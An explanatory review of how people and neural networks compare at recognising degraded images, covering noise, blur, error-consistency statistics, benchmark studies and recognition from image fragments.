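# Human and machine recognition of degraded images, and what the gap shows about learned concepts

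## How people and networks are compared on degraded images

Object recognition is the task of telling what kind of thing an image shows. People do it quickly, and they can still do it when the image is degraded, meaning that it has lost information or gained interference, for example through blur, noise, cropping or reduction to an outline. A blurred photograph of a bicycle keeps the wheels and frame as soft smudges but loses the spokes. A fragment cut from the original photograph may show only a handlebar and part of one wheel, sharp and in full colour. A drawing may show only two circles and a few lines between them. Most people would name the bicycle in all three.

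Most computer systems for recognising objects have been neural networks since the early 2010s, and for years they were much worse than people at recognising degraded images. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and three leading networks of the time on twelve kinds of degradation. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other kind, slightly better with low contrast and much better with blur and strong noise. Newer networks have closed much of that gap in accuracy, but they still tend to make mistakes on different images than people do.

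This raises two questions. Do a network's failures show that its concepts are unlike ours? And would a network's judgments come closer to ours if it relied more on an object's shape and less on its surface texture?

Here, a concept is whatever in a person or a network sorts things into a kind and supports further inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a bicycle can pick out bicycles and infer that they have pedals and will fall over unless propped up. A recognition task tests only the sorting. A network that sorts blurred bicycles badly may have a different concept from a person's, or it may have much the same concept but be worse at getting from the pixels to that concept, like a short-sighted person without glasses. Mistakes on degraded images are therefore indirect evidence about concepts, and the strength of that evidence depends a good deal on how the test works.

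### What a network learns from labelled photographs

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. It is usually trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 narrow categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per category. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the photograph's label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right label more probable. The program repeats this batch by batch, going through the whole collection many times.

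The training labels don't define a bicycle or specify which parts of one matter. The network can lower its error by using any regularity in the pixels that predicts the label, whether it is the layout of wheels and frame, the fine pattern of spokes, or the tarmac that bicycles tend to stand on. Researchers call a regularity a shortcut when it works on the training photographs but fails elsewhere. New photographs from the same source will not reveal a shortcut, since it works on them too, but an out-of-distribution image, one of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data, may reveal it. Degraded images are useful because they can expose shortcuts in this way, and also because they are hard to recognise.

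Three kinds of network come up again and again in these comparisons.

- A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. Filters in the first layer pick up things like edges at a given angle, and later layers combine those responses over larger and larger areas. CNNs were the standard in vision until about 2020.
- A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so that distant parts of an object can affect each other from the first layer on.
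- A vision-language model learns from images together with text, and can name or describe what an image shows.

Vision-language models come in two designs. A dual encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, has one network for images and another for text, trained together to place each image close to its own caption and far from other captions. To classify an image, it compares the image with short phrases containing the category names and picks the closest phrase. In the autoregressive design, a language model receives pieces of the image along with a question and produces an answer in words. Most general-purpose AI models that people now use on pictures have this design.

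These families differ in their training data as well as their design, so differences in their results may not come from design alone. The CLIP model in the comparisons below trained on 400 million images, around three hundred times as many as ImageNet has. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of design and data by testing 52 networks that varied in architecture, training method and amount of data. The amount of data had the largest effect on how well a network handled degraded images.

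An image can be out-of-distribution for one network and fairly ordinary for another, depending on their training data. Researchers can be fairly sure that a particular distortion was absent from training if a network was trained on ImageNet, but not if it was trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many of their odder distortions, but likely to include plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

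### One trial of the standard experiment

The usual procedure comes from the 2018 experiments. A person sits in a dark room with their chin on a rest, 123 cm from a screen. A small square appears in the centre for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze. The image replaces it for 200 milliseconds, about six centimetres wide. A patch of random noise, the mask, follows for another 200 milliseconds. Then sixteen icons appear, and the person has 1,500 milliseconds to click one of them:

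five animals (dog, cat, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, keyboard and clock).

Participants must guess if they are unsure, so random guessing would be correct in 1 of 16 trials, or 6.25%. Trials without a click, about 2% of the total, count as errors. Each trial takes 2.2 seconds, and one session has more than a thousand trials.

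The short exposure makes the comparison fairer to the network. In most of the classifiers tested, information passes once from input to output. The brain has feedback connections throughout, so later stages of processing can influence earlier ones, and a person with more time can also move their eyes and reconsider. But people can recognise an object in an ordinary photograph within a single fixation, in less than 200 milliseconds. Removing the image at that point and replacing it with noise holds the person to something close to a single pass. This limits feedback as far as a behavioural experiment can, though it may not eliminate it.

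In these studies, "human accuracy" means accuracy after a glimpse. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much viewing conditions can matter. Its 153 participants answered questions about images from ten existing tests, either after an 80-millisecond glimpse or with unlimited time, and either with or without reading the question first. Accuracy was 66.9% after a glimpse without the question first, and 81.0% with the question first and unlimited time. Of 20 vision-language models tested on the same items, 13 beat the people who had a glimpse and only 6 beat the people who had unlimited time. The images were ordinary pictures and many of the questions went beyond naming an object, so the 14-point difference does not carry over to recognizing objects in degraded images. Still, any report that a network "outperforms humans" on degraded images should include the exposure time.

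A short exposure also means that the person is in effect judging a slightly blurred image, while the network receives every pixel. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that at 200 milliseconds, early human vision passes coarse patterns better than fine ones.

The network's answer format makes the comparison difficult. A network trained on ImageNet gives probabilities for 1,000 narrow categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog that few people could tell apart. People shown a dog say "dog", an everyday name of the kind psychologists call a basic or entry-level category. The experimenters used WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of other things, to find the ImageNet categories that belong under each of the sixteen names. They found 227 and ignored the rest.

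The remaining step is to turn 227 probabilities into one choice, and the method used can change the answer. The 2018 experiments added up the probabilities in each category. If the list had 100 breeds of dog and 2 kinds of elephant, and the network gave a murky image a probability of 0.004 for each breed and 0.15 for each elephant, the sums would be 0.40 for dog and 0.30 for elephant. The choice would be dog, only because the list has so many breeds. Later studies average the probabilities instead, which in this example gives 0.004 for dog and 0.15 for elephant, so the choice would be elephant. Averaging is the right correction for an experiment that shows all sixteen categories equally often, because it removes the advantage a category gets from having many entries in the training set. Another option is to retrain the network's last layer on sixteen categories, but Geirhos and colleagues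 decided against this in 2021 because retraining involves many small choices, any of which could bias the result.

Dual encoders need no such mapping. They can compare the image with the sixteen names directly.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

In the 2018 experiments, each person saw a different random selection of images, so researchers could compare how often people and networks were right but not determine whether they were right about the same images. In a 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues solved this problem by showing the same images to several people. The resulting model-vs-human benchmark, which researchers still use, contains 17 sets of degraded or altered images and 85,120 responses from 90 human observers.

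Twelve of the sets alter photographs with a manipulation that either varies in strength or is simply present or absent. These manipulations include blur, added noise, reduced contrast, removal or reversal of colour, rotation, and several ways of scrambling an image's structure. The other five sets are sketches, outlines from an edge detector, black silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

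Only four people provided the human data for each of the twelve manipulation sets, and five to ten for each of the other five sets. The small samples were deliberate, as laboratory studies of perception often put a few observers through many trials under tight control, whereas an online study would give many observers a few trials each. The experimenters tested everyone's eyesight, gave them 320 practice trials, controlled the timing to the millisecond and paid a bonus for accuracy. This made the data clean, but the benchmark's human results for blur and noise describe only four particular people for each manipulation.

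The benchmark's scores exclude the undistorted or easiest version of each manipulation, which tests nothing unusual, and every condition in which people average below 20% correct. If people are guessing, their errors are random, so there is no pattern for a network to match. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalyzed the same human data and found accuracy reliably above chance in 54 of 65 conditions, which leaves 11 in which people may have been guessing.

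Xu and colleagues also object to the way the benchmark averages over strengths of distortion. A blur setting of 10 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common unit, and a "strong" level of one may be easier than a "weak" level of the other. They instead rated every condition by how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted images, relative to how much accuracy varied among people on those images. People's mistakes were more alike across two conditions of similar difficulty than across two conditions with the same type of distortion. Whether CNNs or vision transformers made more human-like mistakes also depended on difficulty, with the order reversing between moderately hard and very hard images. An average over all strengths would have hidden this reversal.

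### Error consistency

We can learn little from accuracy alone about how an observer reaches an answer. Two observers could both get 75% of a set of images right, with one failing on every picture with a cluttered background and the other on every picture taken from an odd angle. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed comparing observers image by image, and most of the field has adopted their measure, error consistency.

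The comparison starts by marking each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. This share is not enough by itself, because two accurate observers agree on most images even if they never make a mistake on the same one. For example, two observers that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images.

So the next step is to work out how much agreement chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they are both right with probability $p_1 p_2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The expected agreement is the sum:

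$$\text{expected} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most that could lie beyond it. The statistic is known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

A kappa of 0 means that the observers share no more errors than expected by chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A negative value means that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

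Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a network gets 70. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If they agree on 72 images, kappa is (0.72 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.26. The table shows this case between two others with the same accuracies.

| | Unrelated errors | Worked example | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 61 | 70 |
| Only the person right | 24 | 19 | 10 |
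| Only the network right | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The last column shows how a difference in accuracy limits agreement. The network makes ten more mistakes than the person, so they must differ on at least ten images. Observed agreement therefore cannot exceed 1 − |$p_1$ − $p_2$|, which is 0.90 here, and kappa cannot exceed about 0.74. A wider gap in accuracy would lower these limits.

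This changes how one should read some well-known early results. On cue-conflict images, with the shape category as the right answer, *Beyond accuracy* reported a kappa of 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard CNN, compared with 0.331 between one person and another. It concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies. It also reported average accuracy on those images of about 0.78 for people and 0.18 for ResNet-50. With those accuracies, the highest kappa the network could have reached is about 0.12. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.05 for the edge-detector outlines. The networks did differ from people on these images, since they failed on most of what people could recognise, but the near-zero kappas add much less evidence of that difference than they appear to.

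Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that many of the benchmark's comparisons between people and networks involve large gaps in accuracy, while comparisons between two people seldom do. These gaps therefore account for part of the difference in kappa between the two kinds of comparison. Kappa would also fall if a network became much more accurate than people. If one side makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other side does.

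Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive reading of kappa. Suppose the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a fraction $c$ of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, observed agreement is $c + (1-c) \times \text{expected}$, which makes kappa equal to $c$. A kappa of 0.3 between equally accurate observers is therefore what would result if one copied 30% of the other's results. When their accuracies differ, the formula needs a correction factor. In the worked example, the network's kappa of 0.26 corresponds to copying about 31% of the person's results. The factor disappears when the people are right on exactly half the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend images of about that difficulty for comparing several networks with people.

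### What a kappa leaves out, and how noisy it is

Kappa does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If the image shows a dog, the person says "cat" and the network says "truck", that counts as agreement. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The limitation matters for studying concepts, because taking a dog for a cat and taking it for a truck suggest quite different things about how an observer has sorted the world. Goel and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the probabilities a model gives to every option. Xu and colleagues keep kappa and add misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers chose the same wrong category on the images they both got wrong.

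A high kappa would not prove that two observers use the same strategy either, because shared errors are necessary for this but not sufficient. *Beyond accuracy* gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that follow different procedures but always produce the same sorted list. The reverse inference is safer, since two observers with similar accuracy but unrelated errors probably use different strategies.

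The natural yardstick for a network's kappa is the kappa between two people. People do not agree perfectly with each other about which images are hard, and on the worst images they barely agree at all, so no one should expect a network to get close to 1. Studies also differ in whom they compare the network with, which makes their figures hard to line up:

- The model-vs-human benchmark takes each person separately, then averages over people, over strengths of distortion, and finally over the 17 sets.
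- Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, a newer test set meant for networks trained on web-scale data, have one human answer per image and pool the answers of different people into a single list.
- *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses the share of ten observers who got each image right.
- Kang and colleagues use the majority answer, which smooths out individual slips.

Sampling noise also affects measured kappa. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that, even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the size of the whole difference between people and networks in the 2021 benchmark. Measured kappa also tends to be too low when accuracy is close to 0 or 100% and there are few images.

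They then estimated the uncertainty in the benchmark itself by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the real data, with repeats allowed, recalculated every score, and repeated this 10,000 times. The results supported the main finding that people agree with each other more than any of the 52 networks agrees with them, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain. Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that reuses the same human data, any of the top ten networks might have been the true runner-up.

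They recommend that new experiments use at least 1,000 trials per observer and keep accuracy around 75%, never above 90%. The benchmark's silhouette and outline sets have 160 images each, so a kappa calculated from either set alone has a wide margin of error.

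## Noise, blur and low contrast

In ordinary photography, a camera sensor produces noise in dim light, a moving camera blurs the picture, and fog lowers the contrast. Researchers can also apply each of these degradations to a clean photograph at any strength, which makes them convenient for comparing people with networks.

### What each degradation does to an image

A greyscale photograph is a grid of numbers, usually running from 0 for black to 255 for white. Noise changes these numbers at random. The experiments below use four kinds:

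- Uniform noise adds a random number to each pixel, with every value between two fixed limits equally likely.
- Gaussian noise draws the numbers from a bell curve, so most pixels change a little and a few change a lot.
- Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels pure black or pure white and leaves the rest alone.
- Fourier phase-scrambled noise has the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as a natural photograph, but in scrambled positions. Neighbouring pixels get similar values, so it looks like cloud.

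Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Its effect depends on spatial frequency, which is how fine a pattern is: coarse outlines have low frequencies and fine detail has high ones. If a Gaussian blur has a width of $\sigma$ pixels, a pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels keeps this fraction of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

A blur with a width of 5 pixels leaves bicycle spokes 8 pixels apart with less than a thousandth of their original contrast. A pattern that repeats every 60 pixels, about the size of a wheel, keeps 87%. Blur is therefore a low-pass filter, which means it keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail.

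Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards mid-grey by the same proportion. At 10% contrast, a pixel that was 100 steps brighter than grey is only 10 steps brighter. Coarse and fine patterns fade equally, and a computer could restore the picture by multiplying each pixel's difference from grey, except for detail lost to rounding. At 1% contrast, only about three of the 256 grey levels are left.

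Noise obscures fine detail more than coarse structure. The first three kinds spread their energy evenly over all frequencies, while most of the energy in a photograph is in its coarse patterns, so the noise masks the fine patterns first. Averaging over a block of 5 × 5 pixels cuts independent noise to a fifth and barely affects anything much larger than the block. An observer that relied on coarse outlines could therefore cope with both noise and blur, while one that relied on fine texture would lose its evidence under blur and get false evidence under noise.

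### The first comparisons

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people online to tell apart ten dog breeds. They dropped one participant who scored 8% on clean photographs, and the others averaged 92.9%. The main test used another 200 photographs, half with five levels of Gaussian noise and half with five levels of blur. Participants had unlimited time and could look at example pictures of each breed as they answered.

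Dodge and Karam gave three CNNs the same test. The networks did about as well as people on clean images but much worse on degraded ones. Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned the networks, continuing their training with noise or blur added to half of the dog photographs. The networks improved but still did much worse than people. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. The errors made by people and networks were barely correlated, so Dodge and Karam suggested that the two might represent images differently.

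The procedure may have favoured people somewhat. Each image appeared first at its strongest distortion, and a correct answer there counted as correct for all the weaker levels. A person who could make out nothing could guess again at each level. The networks trained only on clean images tended to name the same one or two breeds for nearly every highly distorted image, so they gained little from repeated tries.

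In a second experiment, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam no longer gave people unlimited time. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds to eight people in a laboratory. The categories were easy, such as butterfly, elephant and flamingo, and people got 99.3% of the clean images right. This time the fine-tuned networks came close to people at most levels of noise and blur, and their confusions between categories looked more human than those of networks trained on clean images. People still did better at the strongest levels. However, no noise mask followed the image, so the brain could keep processing it after it disappeared.

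In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve degradations and 82,880 trials, with five or six observers in most experiments. The networks were less accurate than people on most of the degradations. As the images got worse, people kept using all sixteen categories about equally often, while each network increasingly assigned images to just a few. ResNet-152, a very deep CNN, classified almost every image with strong uniform noise as "bottle". Under phase noise, which scrambles the positions of an image's own patterns, its classifications were skewed towards "dog" and "bird".

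This kind of collapse makes it harder to draw conclusions about concepts. When a network labels every image a bottle, the noise has probably pushed its internal signals into a range that training never shaped, where one category happens to score highest. Labeling an elephant a bottle under these conditions doesn't show that the network confuses the two concepts.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

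Dodge and Karam objected that an early version of the 2018 work gave people an unfair advantage, since people may have seen blurred and noisy images before and the networks had not trained on them. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate ResNet-50 on each distortion, starting from random weights and using about a quarter of a million photographs from the sixteen categories.

These networks beat people by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on, so the standard design could handle strong noise and blur with the right training. The fine-tuned networks of 2017 had probably fallen short because they had only 25 original training images per category and, in the first experiment, because the people they were compared with could take as long as they liked.

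But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people do about equally well on both.

Training on more varied images did not solve the problem either. One network was trained on every kind of image in the experiment except uniform noise, and another on every kind except salt-and-pepper noise. Both were highly accurate on the kinds of image they had trained on, but scored between 11% and 14% on the noise left out of their training. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

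This suggests that the networks had learned to undo particular distortions rather than to recognise objects despite distortion. People seem able to do the second, even when the distortion is new to them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival parade.

Later experiments found more transfer. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) trained the CNN VGG-19 on Gaussian noise mixed with clean images, and it did well on salt-and-pepper noise. A version trained on a thousand categories with both Gaussian and phase-scrambled noise also beat the standard network at recognising vehicles in real-world bad weather. Transfer was limited here too, since training on only one of these two noise types did not help with the other.

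Several differences could explain why this network generalised to salt-and-pepper noise when the 2018 networks did not. Jang and colleagues used a different design and started from a network already trained on ImageNet. They also used Gaussian noise, which sometimes moves a pixel very far from its true value, as salt-and-pepper noise does and bounded uniform noise does not. Neither experiment separates the effects of these differences.

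The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues provides a further counterexample. It included SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels by having it match differently altered copies of the same photograph. The alterations were cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur, but not noise, yet SimCLR networks were unusually good with uniform noise. They also did well with low contrast and with images stripped of their coarse structure. Networks trained with labels and the same alterations did just as well, so the benefit came from the altered images rather than the absence of labels.

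Training on a limited set of distortions can therefore give networks some general tolerance. But how similar two distortions look to people is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other.

### Does training on degraded images make networks agree with people?

A network could match human accuracy on noisy images and still find different images hard. Jang and colleagues looked at both things.

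They first compared 20 people with eight standard CNNs on 800 photographs from sixteen categories. Each photograph was mixed with noise, and its share of the mixture ranged from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean photograph). The table shows the share observers needed to get half the images right.

| | Gaussian noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

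People needed much less signal than the networks in both kinds of noise. Cloudy, phase-scrambled noise was harder for people than independent pixel noise, but the reverse was true for seven of the eight networks. Jang and colleagues had not expected the networks' result, because simply averaging over neighbouring pixels removes independent noise. The standard networks apparently did not do this averaging well.

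After training on both kinds of noise, VGG-19 needed less signal than any of the 20 people. Phase-scrambled noise also became the harder of the two for the network, as it is for people.

In a second experiment, 20 observers watched each photograph emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and stopped the display when they could name the object, with higher pay for earlier correct answers. The noise levels at which they stopped gave each image a human threshold. These thresholds correlated at 0.24 with those of a VGG-19 trained only on clean images, and at 0.53 with those of the noise-trained version. Based on the squared correlations, noise training raised the share of the variation between images that the network accounted for from about 6% to 28%.

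When Jang and colleagues split the observers at random into two halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.94. That is a demanding standard for a single network, because pooling people removes most individual differences. Still, human thresholds clearly follow a pattern that the noise-trained network only partly shares.

The observers also marked the part of each picture they had relied on, and Jang and colleagues compared these marks with the regions that contributed most to each network's decision. The regions matched the marks fairly well for both networks on nearly clean images, but only for the noise-trained network in heavy noise.

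Where the training changed the network matters for the question of concepts. In VGG-19, which has 19 layers of weights, noise training left the first layer almost unchanged and altered layers 2 to 17, the higher ones somewhat more. The last two layers, which have more to do with an object's category than with its appearance, hardly changed. The network seems to have kept its way of sorting objects and improved the earlier processing of the pixels, which fits the comparison with a short-sighted person. But this is one analysis of one network, so it is weak evidence on its own.

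Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, extended the method to several degradations. Groups of 20 people named objects as they emerged from blur or from noise. The researchers trained two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19, on clean images or on images with blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, or artificial snow, fog and rain. Training on any of these degradations brought the networks' thresholds closer to human ones. Blur training gave the broadest robustness, covering both blur and noise, while noise training helped a lot with noise and modestly with blur. Yet the noise-trained networks matched people best.

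Training on weather-degraded images helped least. Parde and colleagues attribute this to the weather effects being mild, since training with weak noise helped about as little. If they are right, a network must train on nearly unrecognisable images before its difficulties start to resemble ours.

### What larger training sets changed

By 2021, networks were making large gains on degraded images simply by training on more pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 image sets in the model-vs-human benchmark, including uniform noise and low contrast. People were still more accurate on blurred images, sketches, silhouettes, outlines and cue-conflict images.

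| Network | Training images | Accuracy over the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (CNN) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP (dual encoder) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet (CNN) | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

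Noisy Student, which was trained partly on labels an earlier network had predicted, was far more accurate than people overall. ViT-L also exceeded the average human accuracy, but transformers were not generally more accurate than CNNs once Geirhos and colleagues accounted for the amount of training data.

The most accurate network was among the least human-like in its errors. This is partly because a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. If a person gets 70% of a set right and a network gets 90%, their error consistency (kappa) cannot exceed about 0.41. On the twelve sets where networks were more accurate than people, further gains in network accuracy lowered this limit. On the five sets where people were more accurate, such gains raised the limit, and more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

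Arithmetic does not explain CLIP, though. It was about as accurate as ViT-L and agreed with people noticeably more. Geirhos and colleagues looked for the reason:

- The amount of data could not be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student had nearly as much.
- Better labels did not seem to be the cause. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels supplied by CLIP was no more robust than an ordinary one.
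- Learning from images and text together was not enough either. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network did surprisingly badly on most of the tests.

They concluded that the training method and the transformer design worked in combination.

The networks meanwhile agreed strongly with each other. On sketches, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.74 with VGG-16, a quite different CNN trained on the same photographs, but only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, many of the errors that separate networks from people come from ImageNet, and a network trained on other data may not make them.

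### Distortions that are rare even on the web

These gains are hard to credit to better recognition, because the usual test distortions are no longer new to networks trained on web images. *LAION-C* shows that close matches to these distortions are easy to find in LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. A network trained on such a collection may handle blur because it trained on blur, which would repeat the 2018 result on a much larger scale.

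The test set therefore uses six artificial distortions that should be rare anywhere. Nineteen people and 58 networks sorted the images into 16 categories that differ slightly from the usual ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five distortion strengths. EVA-G is a large vision transformer.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
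| Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace each tile | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Glitched: strips and colours shift sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the image | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares alternately lighter and darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes: hundreds of figures cover the image | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
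| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Overall | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

Machines now lead on accuracy here, by a wide margin on uneven lighting and covered objects. People match or slightly beat them where the distortion breaks up edges and texture across the whole image. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, so a short viewing time does not explain the machines' lead. The overall "best person" figure of 55.2 is also generous to people, because each participant saw only two of the distortions and the figure combines different people's best results.

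OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both general-purpose models, did better overall than the average person, with Gemini scoring 50.2%. Both date from 2024, and several generations of models have followed them, so current general-purpose models would probably score higher.

It is less clear how the networks do it. Stickers cover about two thirds of the object at the weakest setting and more than nine tenths at the strongest. *LAION-C* suggests that the networks use bits of background visible between the stickers. EVA models also learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, which is good practice for recognizing covered objects. The networks' error consistency with people was no higher than about 0.45, in the same range as for older networks on older tests, so the large gains in accuracy had not made their errors more like people's.

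Retraining on the distortions confirmed that the images contain more information than people use. One vision transformer's score rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. A model that perfectly imitated human vision would therefore fall short of the best achievable score on this test, and a high score may come from evidence that people ignore or cannot see.

### Vision-language models under corruption

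A vision-language model that writes its answers can also fail by falling back on answers that are likely under its language model. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* that this explanation leaves out differences between corruptions. Some mainly damage an object's shape and others its texture, and the resulting mistakes differ. Depending on the corruption, a model might mistake a degraded picture of a dog for an animal with a similar outline or for one with similar fur.

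The proposed remedy needs no retraining. The model processes the original image and two altered copies, one reduced to edges, which removes texture but keeps shape, and one cut up and rearranged like a jigsaw, which removes shape but keeps texture. The model's answers to the copies reveal its shape and texture biases, and the method uses them to correct its answer to the original.

Qiu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on pairs of corruptions. Its average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 57.3%. The order of the corruptions mattered a great deal. The unaided model scored 49.5% on noise followed by blur and 25.1% on blur followed by noise. This is to be expected because blurring averages neighboring pixels. A blur applied second smooths away much of the noise, while noise applied second covers an image that has already lost its detail.

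Newer models may well do better than LLaVA-1.5, and overall accuracy can hide how much damage a corruption does. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests for consisting largely of items that barely distinguish between models.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bao and colleagues on a weakness particular to dual encoders such as CLIP. They report that as corruption gets stronger, CLIP's internal representations of different images become more alike, both within a category and between categories. This makes it harder for the model to tell a dog from a truck, even if it can do so easily in a clear picture.

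### Mild and severe degradation

Xu and colleagues used the 2021 data to build a scale of human difficulty, which helps show where the errors diverge. On this scale, the benchmark's conditions fall into four groups: about as easy as clean images, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people are guessing. They left out the last group and compared CNNs, vision transformers and dual encoders on the moderately hard and very hard images.

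On moderately hard images, CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though transformers tend to be more accurate on clean images. On very hard images, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the CNNs' error consistency with people fell to almost zero under strong blur and strong noise. The dual encoders' errors were the most human-like, or close to it, at both difficulty levels. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

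CNNs do surprisingly well here, given how much they rely on texture. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. Mild degradation leaves both shape and texture partly intact, so an observer using shape and another using texture may reach the same answers. Or people may themselves use texture when the image is only slightly degraded. The first explanation is a reason for caution about the whole method, because similar errors on mildly degraded images can come from quite different strategies.

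Error consistency does not measure whether two observers give the same wrong answer. On moderately hard images, several networks chose the same wrong category as a person almost as often as other people did. A mild distortion can make one object look like a particular other object, which misleads both people and networks. With very low contrast, people agreed strongly about which images they could recognise but hardly ever on the wrong answer, as one would expect if they were guessing once the object became invisible. With strong blur, however, people who misread an image still tended to misread it in the same way, and networks shared those misreadings much less often.

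## Recognising objects from fragments

Noise and blur affect the whole image, while cropping, occlusion and broken outlines remove parts of an object, so an observer has to recognise it from what remains. People do this routinely because objects often partly hide one another. Researchers have used fragments to test how little of an object people need to see to recognise it, and whether neural networks can recognise it from the same fragments.

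### Shrinking an image until people cannot name it

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*. They took ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, such as a bicycle, an eagle or a suit, and searched for the smallest patches that people could still name. The search worked like this:

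1. Show a patch to a group of people and ask what the object is.
2. If at least half of them name it, make five slightly reduced versions of the patch, either by cropping it or by lowering its resolution.
3. Show each version to new people, and keep reducing any version that at least half of them can name.
4. Stop at a patch that people can name when they can name none of its five reduced versions.

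A patch that remains at the last step is called a minimal recognisable configuration, or minimal image. About 14,000 people took part online, viewing 3,553 patches in total with no time limit. Each person saw only one patch from each picture and took part only once, because anyone who had seen a larger patch would already know what a smaller one showed. The minimal images were very coarse. Those reused in later experiments averaged about 15 independent samples across, compared with 50 for the full pictures.

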